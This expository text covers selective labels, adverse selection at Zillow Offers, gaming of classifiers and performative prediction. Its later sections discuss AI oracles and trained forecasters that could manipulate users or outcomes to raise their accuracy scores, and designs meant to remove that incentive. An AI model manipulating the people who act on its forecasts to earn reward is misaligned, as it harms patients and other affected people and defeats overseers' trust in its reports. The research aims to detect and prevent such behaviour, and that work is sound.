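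Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used differences between judges to study bail. Courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release more defendants than others. In a policy simulation, an algorithm's decisions reduced crime by up to 24.8% without jailing more people, or reduced the jail population by 42.0% without more crime. The researchers could not have made these estimates from the records of a court that had always followed one algorithm. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, also use differences between bail judges, in New York City. If one judge released nearly everybody, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would be close to the rate for all defendants. No real judge is that lenient, so researchers have to extrapolate from the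 most lenient ones. Arnold and colleagues report that correcting for the missing outcomes of jailed defendants made their algorithm's predictions more accurate.

A trial of a model as an adviser may therefore not show how well the model would do alone. Suppose a lender randomly assigns applications either to officers who see the model's score or to officers who do not. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains a framework by Ben-Michael and colleagues for analysing such a trial. Apart from sampling error, the trial shows how much the score improves or worsens the officers' decisions. It gives only a range for the model's own performance, because the model would approve some people whom the officers refused, and nobody observes whether those people would have repaid. If they are 12 in every 100 applicants, anywhere from none to all 12 might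 default. Combining the outcomes from both groups of officers narrows the range, but leaves some uncertainty about the people who would get a loan only if the model made the decisions.

According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), exact answers would be possible if past decisions depended only on recorded facts and every kind of applicant had a real chance of approval, a condition statisticians call overlap. A fixed rule meets the first condition but not the second, because it never approves applicants above the cut-off. Officers approve at least a few applicants of most kinds, but they fail the first condition because they decide partly for reasons nobody recorded. Approving a few applicants at random satisfies both conditions.

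### Guessing, or lending to find out

Lenders have long tried to fill the gap with reject inference, which estimates how refused applicants would have repaid and adds those estimates to the training data. Most studies tested the method on accepted borrowers, even though its estimates are for refused applicants. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) used more suitable data from Monedo, an online lender that made small loans in Spain. Monedo had approved 1,967 applications at random, including many that it would normally have refused. Of these loans, 66% went bad, meaning that the borrower was behind on payments for at least three months in a row, compared with 39% of the 39,579 that Monedo had accepted in the usual way.

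Monedo historically approved 20–40% of applicants. If the random loans are typical of all applicants, roughly 73–84% of the people it refused would have defaulted, and the other 16–27% would have repaid.

Kozodoi and colleagues' method of reject inference leaves out refused applicants who look very different from any accepted borrower, because a guess about them would be unreliable, and those who look almost the same, because they add little information. A simple model then labels the remaining applicants for whom its predictions are most confident, and a more powerful model trains on the enlarged data. On the random sample, this raised the AUC from 0.798 to 0.817 and lowered the share of bad loans among those the model would approve from 23.9% to 22.1%. Five of the nine correction methods in the study did worse overall than ignoring refused applicants. The worst method was to label all of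 them as defaults, which cut the AUC to 0.668.

Correcting how the lender evaluates a model helped more than correcting how it trains one. When Kozodoi and colleagues measured the AUC only on accepted borrowers, their estimate was off by about 0.12. They then assigned each refused applicant a random outcome, using the probability implied by an older score, recalculated the AUC, and averaged the results over many draws. This reduced the error to about 0.01. In their profit simulation, the better training method raised profit by up to 2.07 cents per dollar lent compared with ignoring refused applicants. Better evaluation raised it by up to 5.67 cents, because a lender with realistic estimates of default rates can choose a better approval rate.

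Neither correction would fix the estimate for the group with the 8% risk. If an older score puts its members at 20%, using that score to fill in the missing outcomes would repeat the mistake. Kozodoi and colleagues needed Monedo's random loans to find out which corrections worked on real borrowers.

Approving refused applicants at random costs money, but often less than the mistake it can reveal. Suppose the lender earns $100 on each repaid loan and loses $733 on each default, the ratio that a 12% cut-off implies. It approves 50 random applicants from the refused group. If their risk really is 20%, it can expect to lose about $3,300. If the risk is 8%, it can expect to make about $1,700 on the test and then about $33,000 a year by lending to all 1,000 applicants in the group. The calculation is much less favourable for a lender like Monedo, where two thirds of random loans went bad. Those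 defaults also leave borrowers with debts they can't repay.

### When the other party chooses

A person who receives an automatic offer to buy or lend often has information that the model lacks. People therefore tend to accept these offers most often when the offers are wrong in their favour, which is called adverse selection.

Zillow's median error was 6.9% for homes that were not for sale. If the errors average zero and follow a normal distribution, half of them fall within 0.674 standard deviations of zero, so the standard deviation σ is 6.9% / 0.674, or about 10.2%. For someone who is just curious about house values, the overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

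Now suppose a company offers to buy every house at its estimated value, and each owner knows the true value and sells only if the offer is higher. The company then buys only the houses that it has overvalued. The average of the positive half of a normal distribution is

σ√(2/π) ≈ 0.80σ,

so the company overpays by 0.80 × 10.2%, or about 8%, even though its estimates are right on average.

The obvious response is to offer less than the estimate. The table shows how this works for owners who insist on the full value and for owners who would accept 10% less for a quick sale.

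| Lowest price the owner accepts | Company's offer | Share of owners who sell | Average overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | The estimate | 50% | 8.2% |
| True value | Estimate less 10% of true value | 16% | 5.4% |
| 10% below true value | The estimate | 84% | 3.0% |
| 10% below true value | Estimate less 5% of true value | 69% | 0.3% |

If owners never sell below true value, lower offers reduce the company's loss on each house but can't remove it, because the company still buys only the houses it bids too much for. To avoid losing money, it needs owners who will accept less than true value for a quick sale. Even if every owner would accept 10% less, the company has to bid about 5% below its estimates to break even before costs.

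The calculation depends on assumptions that are only roughly true. Owners don't know the exact value of their homes, and part of the 6.9% reflects luck in the eventual sale that no owner could foresee, so 8% may be too high. But if very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution, the overpayment would be larger for the same median. The calculation also leaves out fees and any inspection before the sale is final.

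### The optimizer's curse

A buyer can overpay even if the other side has no private information. Suppose three investments are all worth zero, and each has an unbiased estimate whose error has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so a buyer who picks the investment with the highest estimate will overestimate its value by 0.85 on average. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

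The disappointment shrinks as the real differences between the options grow, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their correction (2007) gives a disappointment of 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, compared with 0.22 in the original paper. At that spacing, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time but is usually still disappointed by it. At three standard deviations, the disappointment is 0.07.

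An automated home buyer can suffer from both effects. Its software picks the houses that look like the best bargains, often because it has overestimated their resale value, and the owners then accept the most generous offers. When a lender approves the applicants with the lowest predicted risks, they likewise tend to default more often than predicted.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction, in which the decision-maker pulls each estimate towards the average for similar cases, and pulls harder when the estimate is noisier. If the true values of comparable houses vary as much as the estimation errors do, an estimate 20% above the average for such houses should be reduced to 10% above it. Cross-fitting instead uses one part of the data to choose the best-looking option and another to estimate its value. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares several corrections and finds that cross-fitting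 does best when the options are similar, while methods based on repeated resampling often do well when the differences are moderate. These corrections don't remove adverse selection, because an owner who knows the roof leaks will still accept the corrected offer only if it is too high for a house with a leaking roof.

### Why did Zillow Offers lose money?

Zillow's estimates already influenced sellers' list prices when they were only advice. Through Zillow Offers, the company also bought, renovated and resold houses. In 2021 it made the published estimate an initial cash offer for eligible homes. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of that year and sold only 3,032.

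On 2 November 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close the service and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million, because it had paid more for homes that quarter than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose a further $240–265 million in the next quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy.

The write-down averages about $31,000 for each of the 9,680 homes purchased, or 8% of Zillow's average sale price of $387,000 that quarter. This matches the overpayment calculated above, but probably by coincidence. Zillow was not buying from perfectly informed owners at unadjusted estimates, and a loss of this size has at least three other possible explanations.

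Renovation problems seem the weakest of these explanations. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reports that the company first blamed a labour shortage. In its quarterly results, the company attributed lower *revenue* than expected to limits on how many homes it could renovate and resell. Delays leave a company with unsold houses for longer, which is expensive if prices fall, but they don't explain why this company paid too much for them.

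A turning market is a more plausible explanation for Zillow's losses. Rich Barton, its chief executive, blamed "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices". Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program* quotes Ali Wolf, chief economist at the housing research firm Zonda, as saying that "COVID broke our models". A company that buys in summer and sells in autumn has to predict autumn prices, and if it expects too much growth, it will overpay for every house, however little the owners know. Prices were still rising in most markets in 2021, which should have helped anyone holding houses, but growth slower than forecast could still have caused losses.

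Zillow may also have bid high on purpose to grow. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* quotes the company's view that the business would be consistently profitable only at scale, which gave it a motive. Zillow did not say in its announcement that it overbid deliberately, but few companies would volunteer that.

The best evidence for adverse selection comes from *Why is Intermediating Houses So Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2022), which studied Zillow and other "iBuyers", companies that use software to make quick cash offers on homes. These companies bought at a discount of 3.6 percentage points and resold at about 5% above what they had paid, so many owners evidently accepted less money for a quick sale. But the companies avoided the quarter of houses that were hardest for a statistical model to price, and among the houses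 they did buy, they earned least on the hard-to-price ones. Owners know about things a model can miss, such as a good view or a neighbour's neglected house.

Buchak and colleagues then simulated a hot market, in which an ordinary sale takes about 30 days. A quick offer is worth little in such a market, so owners of good houses list them in the usual way, and most owners who still accept the offer are profiting from a valuation error. In the simulation, about 80% of the houses that the buyer bought after its software rated them as good were in fact poor. The 2021 market was similar. In June 2021, the typical listing found a buyer within 30 days in 67% of US metropolitan areas, up from 5% a year earlier. Other iBuyers appear to have cut their purchases in late 2021, while Zillow kept expanding.

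But Buchak and colleagues' main data predate these events, and the 80% comes from a simulation, so the study shows that conditions favored adverse selection but not how much of the loss it caused. They decline to speculate about why Zillow expanded so aggressively.

Zillow could probably separate the explanations by comparing its offers with the sale prices of houses whose owners refused them and sold to someone else in the same weeks. If the market turned, or if the company deliberately bid high, its offers should have been too high for those houses as well. Under adverse selection, they should have been too high mainly for the houses it bought and too low for the others. The announcement does not include this comparison. Adverse selection probably contributed to the loss, but the public evidence does not show how much.

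### Does advice escape selection?

An estimate used only as advice doesn't cause adverse selection, because sellers can't accept it as an offer. The risk arises when a person or an algorithm bids on the basis of the estimate. A person who walks through the house before bidding can notice damp and correct the estimate. Because the overpayment is proportional to the error, halving the error would halve the 8% overpayment. But inspection takes time, and in Buchak and colleagues' model, a dealer who valued houses perfectly but bought them slowly would get almost no business, because owners were selling to iBuyers for the speed.

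Advice offers less protection against selective labels, which affect human lenders too. Human officers add variation by sometimes overriding the model, but as they come to trust it more, they override it less and produce less evidence of its mistakes. In the example, officers overrode the model in 5% of cases, and the lender corrected its mistake in two years. If they override it in 0.5% of cases, they make about 5 loans a year to the refused group, and the same correction takes more than 16 years.

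Officers who all agree leave the same gap in the data as a fixed rule, because there is no lenient officer to learn from. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose using the experts' shared judgment in place of the missing outcome. This works if the experts agree because they are right, but if they agree because they have all learned to trust the model's 20% prediction, it adds their mistake to the training data.

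An automatic rule that approves a random 5% of the applicants it would otherwise refuse gives better evidence than officers who override the model in 5% of cases, because nobody hand-picks the borrowers. But the lender has to plan the random approvals and accept some losses on those loans, while officers' overrides produce some evidence without any planning.

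## Who gains by manipulating a forecast that others act on?

Homeowners profit from a model's errors without causing them when they accept only offers that are too high. Other people cause errors by gaming the model, which means changing the information it uses about a case to change the decision, without changing what it is meant to predict. For example, if a lender's model favours applicants with large bank balances, an applicant can borrow money from a cousin for a week. The model then predicts a lower risk, although the applicant is no more likely to repay.

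Forecasters have their own motive to manipulate a forecast that other people act on, because they can sometimes improve their accuracy record by making events easier to predict.

### The price of fooling a model

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes gaming as a game with two moves. First, an institution publishes its rule. Then each person changes their features if a better decision is worth more to them than the effort or expense of the change. In the paper's example, a school might want to count the books in applicants' homes, because children from homes with many books tend to do well at school. But books are cheap, and parents can buy many that nobody reads.

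Suppose the school admits children from homes with more than 100 books, a place is worth $500 to a family, and a second-hand book costs $10. A family will buy up to 49 books to get in, so homes with as few as 52 now qualify. The school can allow for this by requiring at least 150 books. A family that starts with 101 can reach the new cut-off for $490, while a family that starts with 100 would have to spend $500 and so gains nothing. The school again admits the families it wanted, without keeping its rule secret. However, families that start with 101 to 149 books now have to buy books they don't want, to get a place they would previously have got for nothing.

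This works because every family faces the same prices. If some families can get books for $5 each, one that starts with 51 can buy 99 more and reach 150. No single cut-off then separates homes that already had many books from homes that can buy them cheaply.

Hardt and colleagues prove that an institution can efficiently learn a nearly optimal rule when the cost of a change depends in a simple way on a person's features before and after it, as it does with books. For arbitrary costs, they prove that finding such a rule is computationally intractable in general. They also tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Removing the link to a malicious site defeats the purpose of a spam message, so that feature is hard for spammers to give up. Their method beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed it only a little.

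A model built without accounting for gaming can lose nearly all its predictive value. In a simulation in *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021), such a model was 81% accurate on people who could not respond to it and about 54% accurate on people who could, where guessing would give 50%. A model built on correct assumptions about those responses was about 80% accurate.

### A field experiment in Kenya

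Those results depend on assumed costs of gaming. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, measured these costs in Nairobi with 1,557 people who installed a smartphone app. The app recorded more than 1,000 features of how they used their phones, much as Kenyan lending apps do to calculate credit scores. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid weekly cash rewards instead.

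In some weeks the reward did not depend on behaviour, which showed how people normally used their phones. In other weeks, each participant could earn money for one randomly chosen behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. This showed how hard each behaviour was to fake. Payment affected the number of texts people sent about 49 times as strongly as the number of people they called during working hours.

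In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they had some trait, such as a high income. The researchers randomly chose which participants saw the formula, along with a calculator for trying it out, and which knew only the trait that earned the reward. They also randomly assigned participants to either a standard rule or a "strategy-robust" rule, which puts less weight on behaviour that is easy to fake. For income, the standard rule deducted about 0.4 cents for each text sent, compared with 0.1 cents under the robust rule.

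Across all the traits, the standard rule's payments missed the right amount by $3.78 (the root mean squared error) when the formula was secret and by $4.64 when participants could see it, an increase of 23%. The robust rule missed by $4.13 when participants could see its formula, 9.3% more than the standard rule did when its formula was secret.

People were clearly better at gaming the formula when they knew it. When it was secret, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction it rewarded, so people often made things worse for themselves. That rose to 75.4% when they could see it, though most of the individual estimates were too noisy to be conclusive.

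The experiment probably understates what a determined person could do. Using data from the earlier weeks, the researchers predicted that the standard rule's error would be $7.78 once people knew the rule, but the actual error was $4.64. Participants had only a week for each challenge, and a fraudster with months to practise might push the error closer to $7.78. The rules were also inaccurate even without manipulation, since phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income, and this limited how much accuracy they could lose.

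A lender that wants a robust rule has to know how hard gaming is, but few lenders will run an experiment of this size to measure it. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026) tests a cheaper method, asking people hypothetical questions about how they would respond to payment. According to the paper's model, a rule based on the survey answers would achieve about 80% of the improvement for income but none for intelligence.

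### Fixed rules, secret rules and human judges

A fixed rule always gives the same answer to the same input, so anyone who can apply repeatedly can experiment on it. Björkegren and colleagues recount a 2015 Bloomberg report about a fraudster who spent several months studying a lender's approvals with 30 different SIM cards. The fraudster worked out the algorithm, took $30,000 in a single day and vanished. The lender had not published its rule, which supports Hardt and colleagues' view that secrecy is not a robust defence. Details leak, and outsiders can infer a rule from its decisions.

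Lenders that rely on secrecy usually retrain their models as well, but retraining can fail to stop the gaming. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a rule with one behaviour that was highly predictive and easy to fake. The first version relied on that behaviour, people faked it, and the retrained version dropped it. People then stopped faking it, so the next version relied on it again. The rule was still alternating after 1,000 rounds. Each version that relied on the behaviour fitted its training data well but predicted very poorly once it was in force. The same cycle occurred in the hospital that treated only patients with grim forecasts, except that here the people being scored cause it on purpose.

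Applicants will find it harder to experiment on a loan officer than on a model, because the officer can ask unexpected questions, may notice the thirtieth similar application, and may disagree with a colleague. But applicants can also rehearse a story for an officer, and officials sometimes take part in the manipulation. An earlier version of the Kenyan study, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight's *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), cites a case from Colombia, where local officials learned the eligibility formula for a social programme. The manipulation that followed was worth 7% of the national health and social security budget. The paper also cites a census that added a question about flat-screen televisions. In a follow-up survey, people under-reported owning one by 16% to look poorer.

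People can therefore game a decision if they can anticipate it, even when it is not automatic. Officers help prevent this to the extent that they look at something the applicant did not know to prepare.

### How an accuracy score rewards manipulation

A forecaster's motive is easiest to see in the way people usually reward forecasts. A proper scoring rule is a reward that is highest, on average, for reporting one's true belief when the report cannot affect the outcome. One example is the quadratic score, which for a yes-or-no event is 1 minus twice the squared error. If the forecaster reports *p* and the true probability is *q*, the expected score is

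1 − 2(*p* − *q*)² − 2*q*(1 − *q*).

The term 2(*p* − *q*)² penalises a report *p* that differs from the true probability *q*. The term 2*q*(1 − *q*) reflects how unpredictable the event is, and ranges from 0 when the outcome is certain to its largest value for a coin toss. A weather forecaster can't change *q*, so they do best by reporting *p* = *q*. If the chance of rain is 0.3, an honest report scores 0.58 on average and a report of 0.5 scores 0.50.

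When people react to the forecast, *q* becomes *f*(*p*), and the forecaster can raise the score by making the event more predictable. The table shows the quadratic score for the hospital from the earlier examples, where 90% of patients die without treatment and 30% die with it.

| What the doctors do | Forecast | True risk that follows | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold treatment above 0.5 | 0.3, self-consistent | 0.3 | 0.58 |
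| Withhold treatment above 0.5 | 0.9, self-consistent and best-scoring | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| Withhold with probability *p* | 0.75, self-consistent | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| Withhold with probability *p* | 1, best-scoring | 0.9 | 0.80 |
| Treat with probability *p* | 0.5625, self-consistent | 0.5625 | 0.508 |
| Treat with probability *p* | 0.545, best-scoring | 0.573 | 0.509 |

With the cut-off, both self-consistent forecasts are accurate, but the forecaster gets a higher reward for the one that leads to most of the patients dying. An honesty audit would not catch this, because a forecaster who reports 0.9 is telling the truth.

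The forecaster still has a motive to manipulate when doctors respond gradually, as people tend to respond to advice. With the earlier reaction *f*(*p*) = 0.3 + 0.6*p*, the best-scoring forecast is again 1 while the true risk is 0.9, so the forecaster is now exaggerating the risk as well as causing deaths. The motive almost disappears only when doctors react against the forecast, by treating the patients with the highest forecast risk. The best forecast then scores about 0.001 better than the self-consistent one.

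### How dishonest can the best forecast be?

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that cases like the hospital are common. They call a forecast honest, or self-consistent, if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once the forecast is out. They prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, the outcome can react to the forecast in a way that leaves exactly one forecast self-consistent but gives a different one a better score. If the reaction is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, setting aside forecasts of exactly 0 or 1.

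Suppose the forecaster raises the honest 0.75 to 0.76. The true risk rises to 0.756, so the report is wrong by 0.004, which lowers the score by about 0.00003 points. But the deaths become slightly more predictable, which raises the score by about 0.006 points. The penalty grows with the square of the error, while the gain grows in proportion to the exaggeration, so the gain is larger than the penalty when the exaggeration is small.

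The same comparison limits how far the forecaster will go. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the truth is at most

*L*<sub>f</sub> *L*<sub>G</sub> / *γ*,

where *L*<sub>f</sub> is the greatest steepness of the reaction, *L*<sub>G</sub> is the greatest rate at which the score rewards more extreme probabilities, and *γ* measures how sharply the score punishes misreporting. For the quadratic score and a yes-or-no event, a more precise version of the bound is

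|*p* − *f*(*p*)| ≤ |*f*′(*p*)| × |*p* − 0.5|.

In the hospital with gradual withholding, the steepness is 0.6 and the best forecast is 1, so the forecast can be wrong by at most 0.3. The actual error is 0.1. If a forecast has so little influence that the steepness is 0.05, the error can't exceed 0.025, which most users could tolerate. However, Oesterheld and colleagues often found errors above 5–10% in their simulations.

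They also show how to design scoring rules that make the bound as small as one likes for yes-or-no questions, and prove that this is impossible for three or more outcomes. Even a bound of zero would not protect the patients in the hospital with a cut-off, because the fatal forecast of 0.9 there is already honest.

Another option is to punish dishonesty directly. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) studies forecasters who face audits. In its model, an event has an underlying probability, and a forecast moves the true probability part of the way towards the forecast. The gradual hospital fits this model, with an underlying probability of 0.75. Suppose an audit penalises the forecaster by *k* times the squared distance between the report and 0.75. Up to *k* = 1.6, the forecaster's best report is still 1. At *k* = 6.4 it falls to 0.80, and it approaches 0.75 only as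 the penalty grows without limit.

Chan's solution is to pay the forecaster a flat fee minus any audit penalty, which makes 0.75 the best report. But the auditor has to know how far the report was from the underlying probability, and a hospital with such an auditor would hardly need the forecaster. Chan also says that it is unclear how to impose an audit penalty on an algorithm.

### When the forecast chooses the action

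Many decisions require comparing several forecasts, one for each possible action. In a decision market, for example, traders bet on what would happen under each action, and the decision-maker takes the action with the best price. Bets on the other actions are cancelled because nobody will find out what those actions would have led to.

Suppose a company can launch one of two products, and an expert knows that the first would succeed with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.1. The company launches the product with the higher forecast and gives the expert a quadratic score for that forecast. If the expert is honest, the company launches the first product and the expert's expected score is 0.52. If the expert reports 0.05 for the first product and the honest 0.1 for the second, the company launches the second, which will probably fail, and the expert's expected score is 0.82. The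 expert also runs no risk of being caught, because the company never launches the first product and so never learns that the forecast of 0.05 was wrong. This is another case of the selective labels problem.

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem is general. As *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) summarises their result, no symmetric scoring rule can guarantee honesty from a single expert if the decision-maker always takes the action with the best forecast. A symmetric rule treats all actions and outcomes alike, so the decision-maker does not have to specify which outcomes are good.

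Yiling Chen and colleagues found a solution in 2011. The decision-maker gives every action some chance of being chosen, then divides each score by the probability of the action taken. Suppose the company launches the recommended product 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time. After the division, the expert's expected score is the sum of the scores for the two forecasts, whichever product the company favours. Honest forecasts give an expected score of 0.52 + 0.82 = 1.34, and falsely reporting 0.05 for the first product lowers it to −0.085 + 0.82 = 0.735.

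The company's success rate falls by 2.5 percentage points, because one launch in 20 is the bad product. The rare action's score is also multiplied by 20, so the expert's pay depends considerably on chance. Hudson points out that a human decision-maker often can't credibly promise to take a terrible action at random. Software can be programmed to do so, which gives an automatic rule the advantage here, at least where the bad action is tolerable. A lender can approve a few risky loans, but a hospital should not withhold a treatment that works to keep its forecaster honest.

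A human reader can also protect against manipulation by trusting the forecast less, but this can lead to worse decisions. In an experiment in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, managers relied too little on market prices when manipulators were in the market. Suspecting manipulation led them to choose worse policies even when there was none.

### Asking a different question

The hospital's trouble comes partly from asking for a single number. The forecaster could instead give two conditional forecasts: 30% of patients die if treated, and 90% die if not. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, prove that a correct set of conditional forecasts always exists if the forecast influences the outcome only through the action. This is true even when no single number would prove correct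 once acted on, as in the hospital that treats patients whose forecast risk of death is above 0.5. The guarantee fails if a grim forecast also harms patients in another way, such as by making them stop eating.

Conditional forecasts ensure that an accurate forecast exists, but they don't remove the forecaster's motive to misreport. Under a quadratic score, the forecaster still earns 0.82 on untreated patients and 0.58 on treated ones, so it gains when doctors withhold treatment. It can persuade them to do so by claiming that 95% of treated patients die, and the claim is never tested because no one is treated. Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule fixes this in general and offer two ways around it.

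The first option is to reward the forecaster mainly for results. The forecaster might receive 1 point for every patient who survives, plus a small bonus for accuracy. Treatment raises survival from 10% to 70%, so as long as the whole bonus is worth less than 0.6 points, the forecaster can't gain by steering doctors away from treatment. The hospital has to know in advance that the gap is that large and put a number on everything it cares about. Hudson regards the need to quantify goals as the main weakness of this approach, because people's goals are hard to specify. Rewarding results also gives the forecaster a stake in the outcome, which the hospital may have wanted to avoid by asking only for a prediction.

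The other way is to stop rewarding predictability. If 100 patients get the same forecast and the same treatment, the hospital can compare the forecast with the share who died and subtract a small correction for chance. A forecast of 0.9 followed by 90 deaths then gets the same near-perfect score as a forecast of 0.3 followed by 30 deaths. The forecaster no longer gains from more deaths, but doesn't gain from preventing them either. The method also needs repeated cases, so it can't be used for one-off decisions such as a merger.

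### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's remedy uses two or more forecasters and pays each one the difference between its score and the average score of the others. The payments sum to zero, so no forecaster gains from a more predictable world. The decision-maker compares the most favourable forecast for each action and takes the action with the best one.

In the product example, suppose both experts report 0.05 for the first product and 0.1 for the second. The company launches the second product, and both experts score 0.82, so each is paid 0. Either expert could do better by telling the truth. If one reports the true probability of 0.6 for the first product, the company launches it, and the honest expert scores 0.52 while the other scores −0.085. The honest expert gains 0.605 and the other loses the same amount. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the company takes the best action and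 gets honest forecasts for it.

The main proofs assume all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Two copies of the same model would at least have the same information, but they would also make the same mistakes, and neither would be penalized for them. Honest forecasts for actions the company does not take are also only weakly in the experts' interest, unless the decision-maker deliberately picks actions on which the experts disagree.

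### Oracles that ignore or limit their own influence

Researchers in AI safety have studied the same problem in oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. A very capable oracle rewarded for accuracy might manipulate its users through its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose two designs in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. One is a *low-bandwidth* oracle, which can transmit only a little information, for example by choosing from a short list of answers. This leaves little room for manipulation, but the list has to be harmless. If the hospital's oracle could answer only 0.3 or 0.9, it would still score best by giving 0.9.

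A *counterfactual* oracle answers as if nobody would read its answer. The system erases a few answers at random before anyone sees them, and scores the oracle only on those. The oracle can't raise its score by influencing readers, because nobody reads the answers that are scored. This assumes that the oracle maximizes its score on each question separately. An oracle that also maximized its score on later questions could use the answers people do read to make those questions easier.

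Suppose the hospital's doctors treat everyone when they have no forecast. The counterfactual forecast is then 0.3, and doctors who withhold treatment above 0.5 will keep treating everyone. If they treat nobody when they have no forecast, the counterfactual forecast is 0.9, and they will keep treating nobody. The design removes the incentive to manipulate, but the usefulness of the forecast depends on what people would have done without it.

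The erasures are also awkward in executive use, because the software needs another way to decide the cases with no forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the world model the system uses to compute its answers, so real users always get an answer. The same paper notes that people sometimes want a counterfactual answer. Someone who asks about future dangers wants to know what would happen if nobody acted on the warning, and then hopes to prevent it.

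In other cases the counterfactual forecast, which assumes that nobody will read it, can mislead. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that anyone who asks a question will read the answer, so such a forecast describes a situation that won't occur. In the hospital where doctors withhold treatment with probability *p* when the forecast risk of death is *p*, and treat everyone if they have no forecast, the counterfactual forecast is 0.3, but 48% of patients die once the doctors read it.

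Heitzig wants to keep the forecast's influence and remove the oracle's freedom to choose between self-consistent answers. The paper's example is a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, when investors will also read the answer. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each come true, so an oracle that picks one of them is deciding the founder's future. Heitzig's oracle reports a set of probabilities instead. It has to be the smallest set *C* with the property that

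*C* = { *f*(*C*′) : *C*′ ⊆ *C* },

where *f*(*C*′) is the probability of success after the oracle announces the set *C*′. In words, a reader can narrow the answer down in any way and act on the narrower version, and the result will still lie within the original answer. Also, every value in the answer is one that some such reading would bring about. Heitzig proves that a smallest set of this kind always exists, so the oracle has nothing left to choose.

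For simple questions, the answer can be an interval. If the outcome rises smoothly with the forecast, and announcing a range never provokes a more extreme reaction than announcing a single value from it, the interval runs from the probability without any forecast to the self-consistent value that repeated asking would reach. If doctors treat everyone when there is no forecast, and withhold treatment gradually as the forecast rises, repeated asking gives 0.3, 0.48, 0.588 and so on, approaching 0.75, so the oracle would report "between 0.3 and 0.75".

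That interval is useful to a doctor, who can see from it how much depends on the reaction. A rule with a cut-off at 0.5 can't use it until someone decides which end to compare with the cut-off. Heitzig suggests that a safety check could use the upper end and then go ahead, hold back or refer the case to someone else. That seems sensible, but it shifts the choice to the person who writes the rule.

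The design also leaves some discretion. With a baseline of 0.4, the smallest set in the startup example includes 0.1 but neither 0.8 nor 0.9, because asking repeatedly from 0.4 leads downwards. A more even-handed version reports everything from 0.1 to 0.9, which is hardly informative. The oracle must also estimate how people would react to answers it has never given, using data only on the answers it has given. Heitzig leaves both problems open.

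### Do trained models act on the motive?

Most of these results describe a forecaster who knows how people will react and picks the best-scoring report. A trained model may or may not behave like that. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), by David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike, provides useful terms for discussing whether it does. An incentive is *present* if some behaviour would improve the model's performance. It is *revealed* to a model if the model would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and otherwise *hidden*. The model *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way.

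In the hospital with gradual withholding, the incentive to forecast 1 exists. Ordinary training does not reveal it because the algorithm treats past records as fixed and adjusts the model to fit them, so repeated retraining led to 0.75 instead.

Hudson lists four ways in which a model could still come to manipulate outcomes. It might search through possible predictions and choose the one with the best expected score. Developers or markets might select between whole models by performance. A model trained only on historical data might generalise unexpectedly once it can influence events. Or developers might replace today's gradual adjustment of parameters with another training method.

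Manipulation seems most likely to happen by accident when someone selects between models. Suppose a software vendor tries several mortality models in different hospitals and keeps the one with the lowest error after a year. If doctors withhold treatment with probability equal to the forecast, a model that forecasts 0.75 has an average squared error of 0.19, and one that forecasts 0.9 has 0.14. The vendor keeps the more pessimistic model and more patients die, although nobody intended this and neither model was trained to manipulate anyone. The vendor could avoid this by comparing survival rates under each model, or by testing the models' accuracy on patients whose doctors did not see the forecasts.

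Experiments have to distinguish a model that has no motive to manipulate from one that has a motive but hasn't learned how. Krueger and colleagues therefore built what they call unit tests, environments so simple that a model will almost certainly pursue any incentive that training reveals to it. If the model doesn't manipulate there, the training method is probably hiding the incentive. The test is weaker evidence about a large model in a complicated setting, which might have a motive for years without acting on it because the behaviour is hard to learn.

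Hudson also trained models in a toy environment that rewarded manipulation. Models trained with the zero-sum objective did not learn to manipulate. In a model that had already learned to, zero-sum training removed the behaviour faster and more completely than taking away the reward for it. So models can learn to manipulate when it is rewarded, at least in an environment built to make it easy. The Kenyan experiment provides much stronger evidence about people, who gamed a real rule for a few dollars within a week of seeing it.

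## How do errors accumulate when no person stands between steps?

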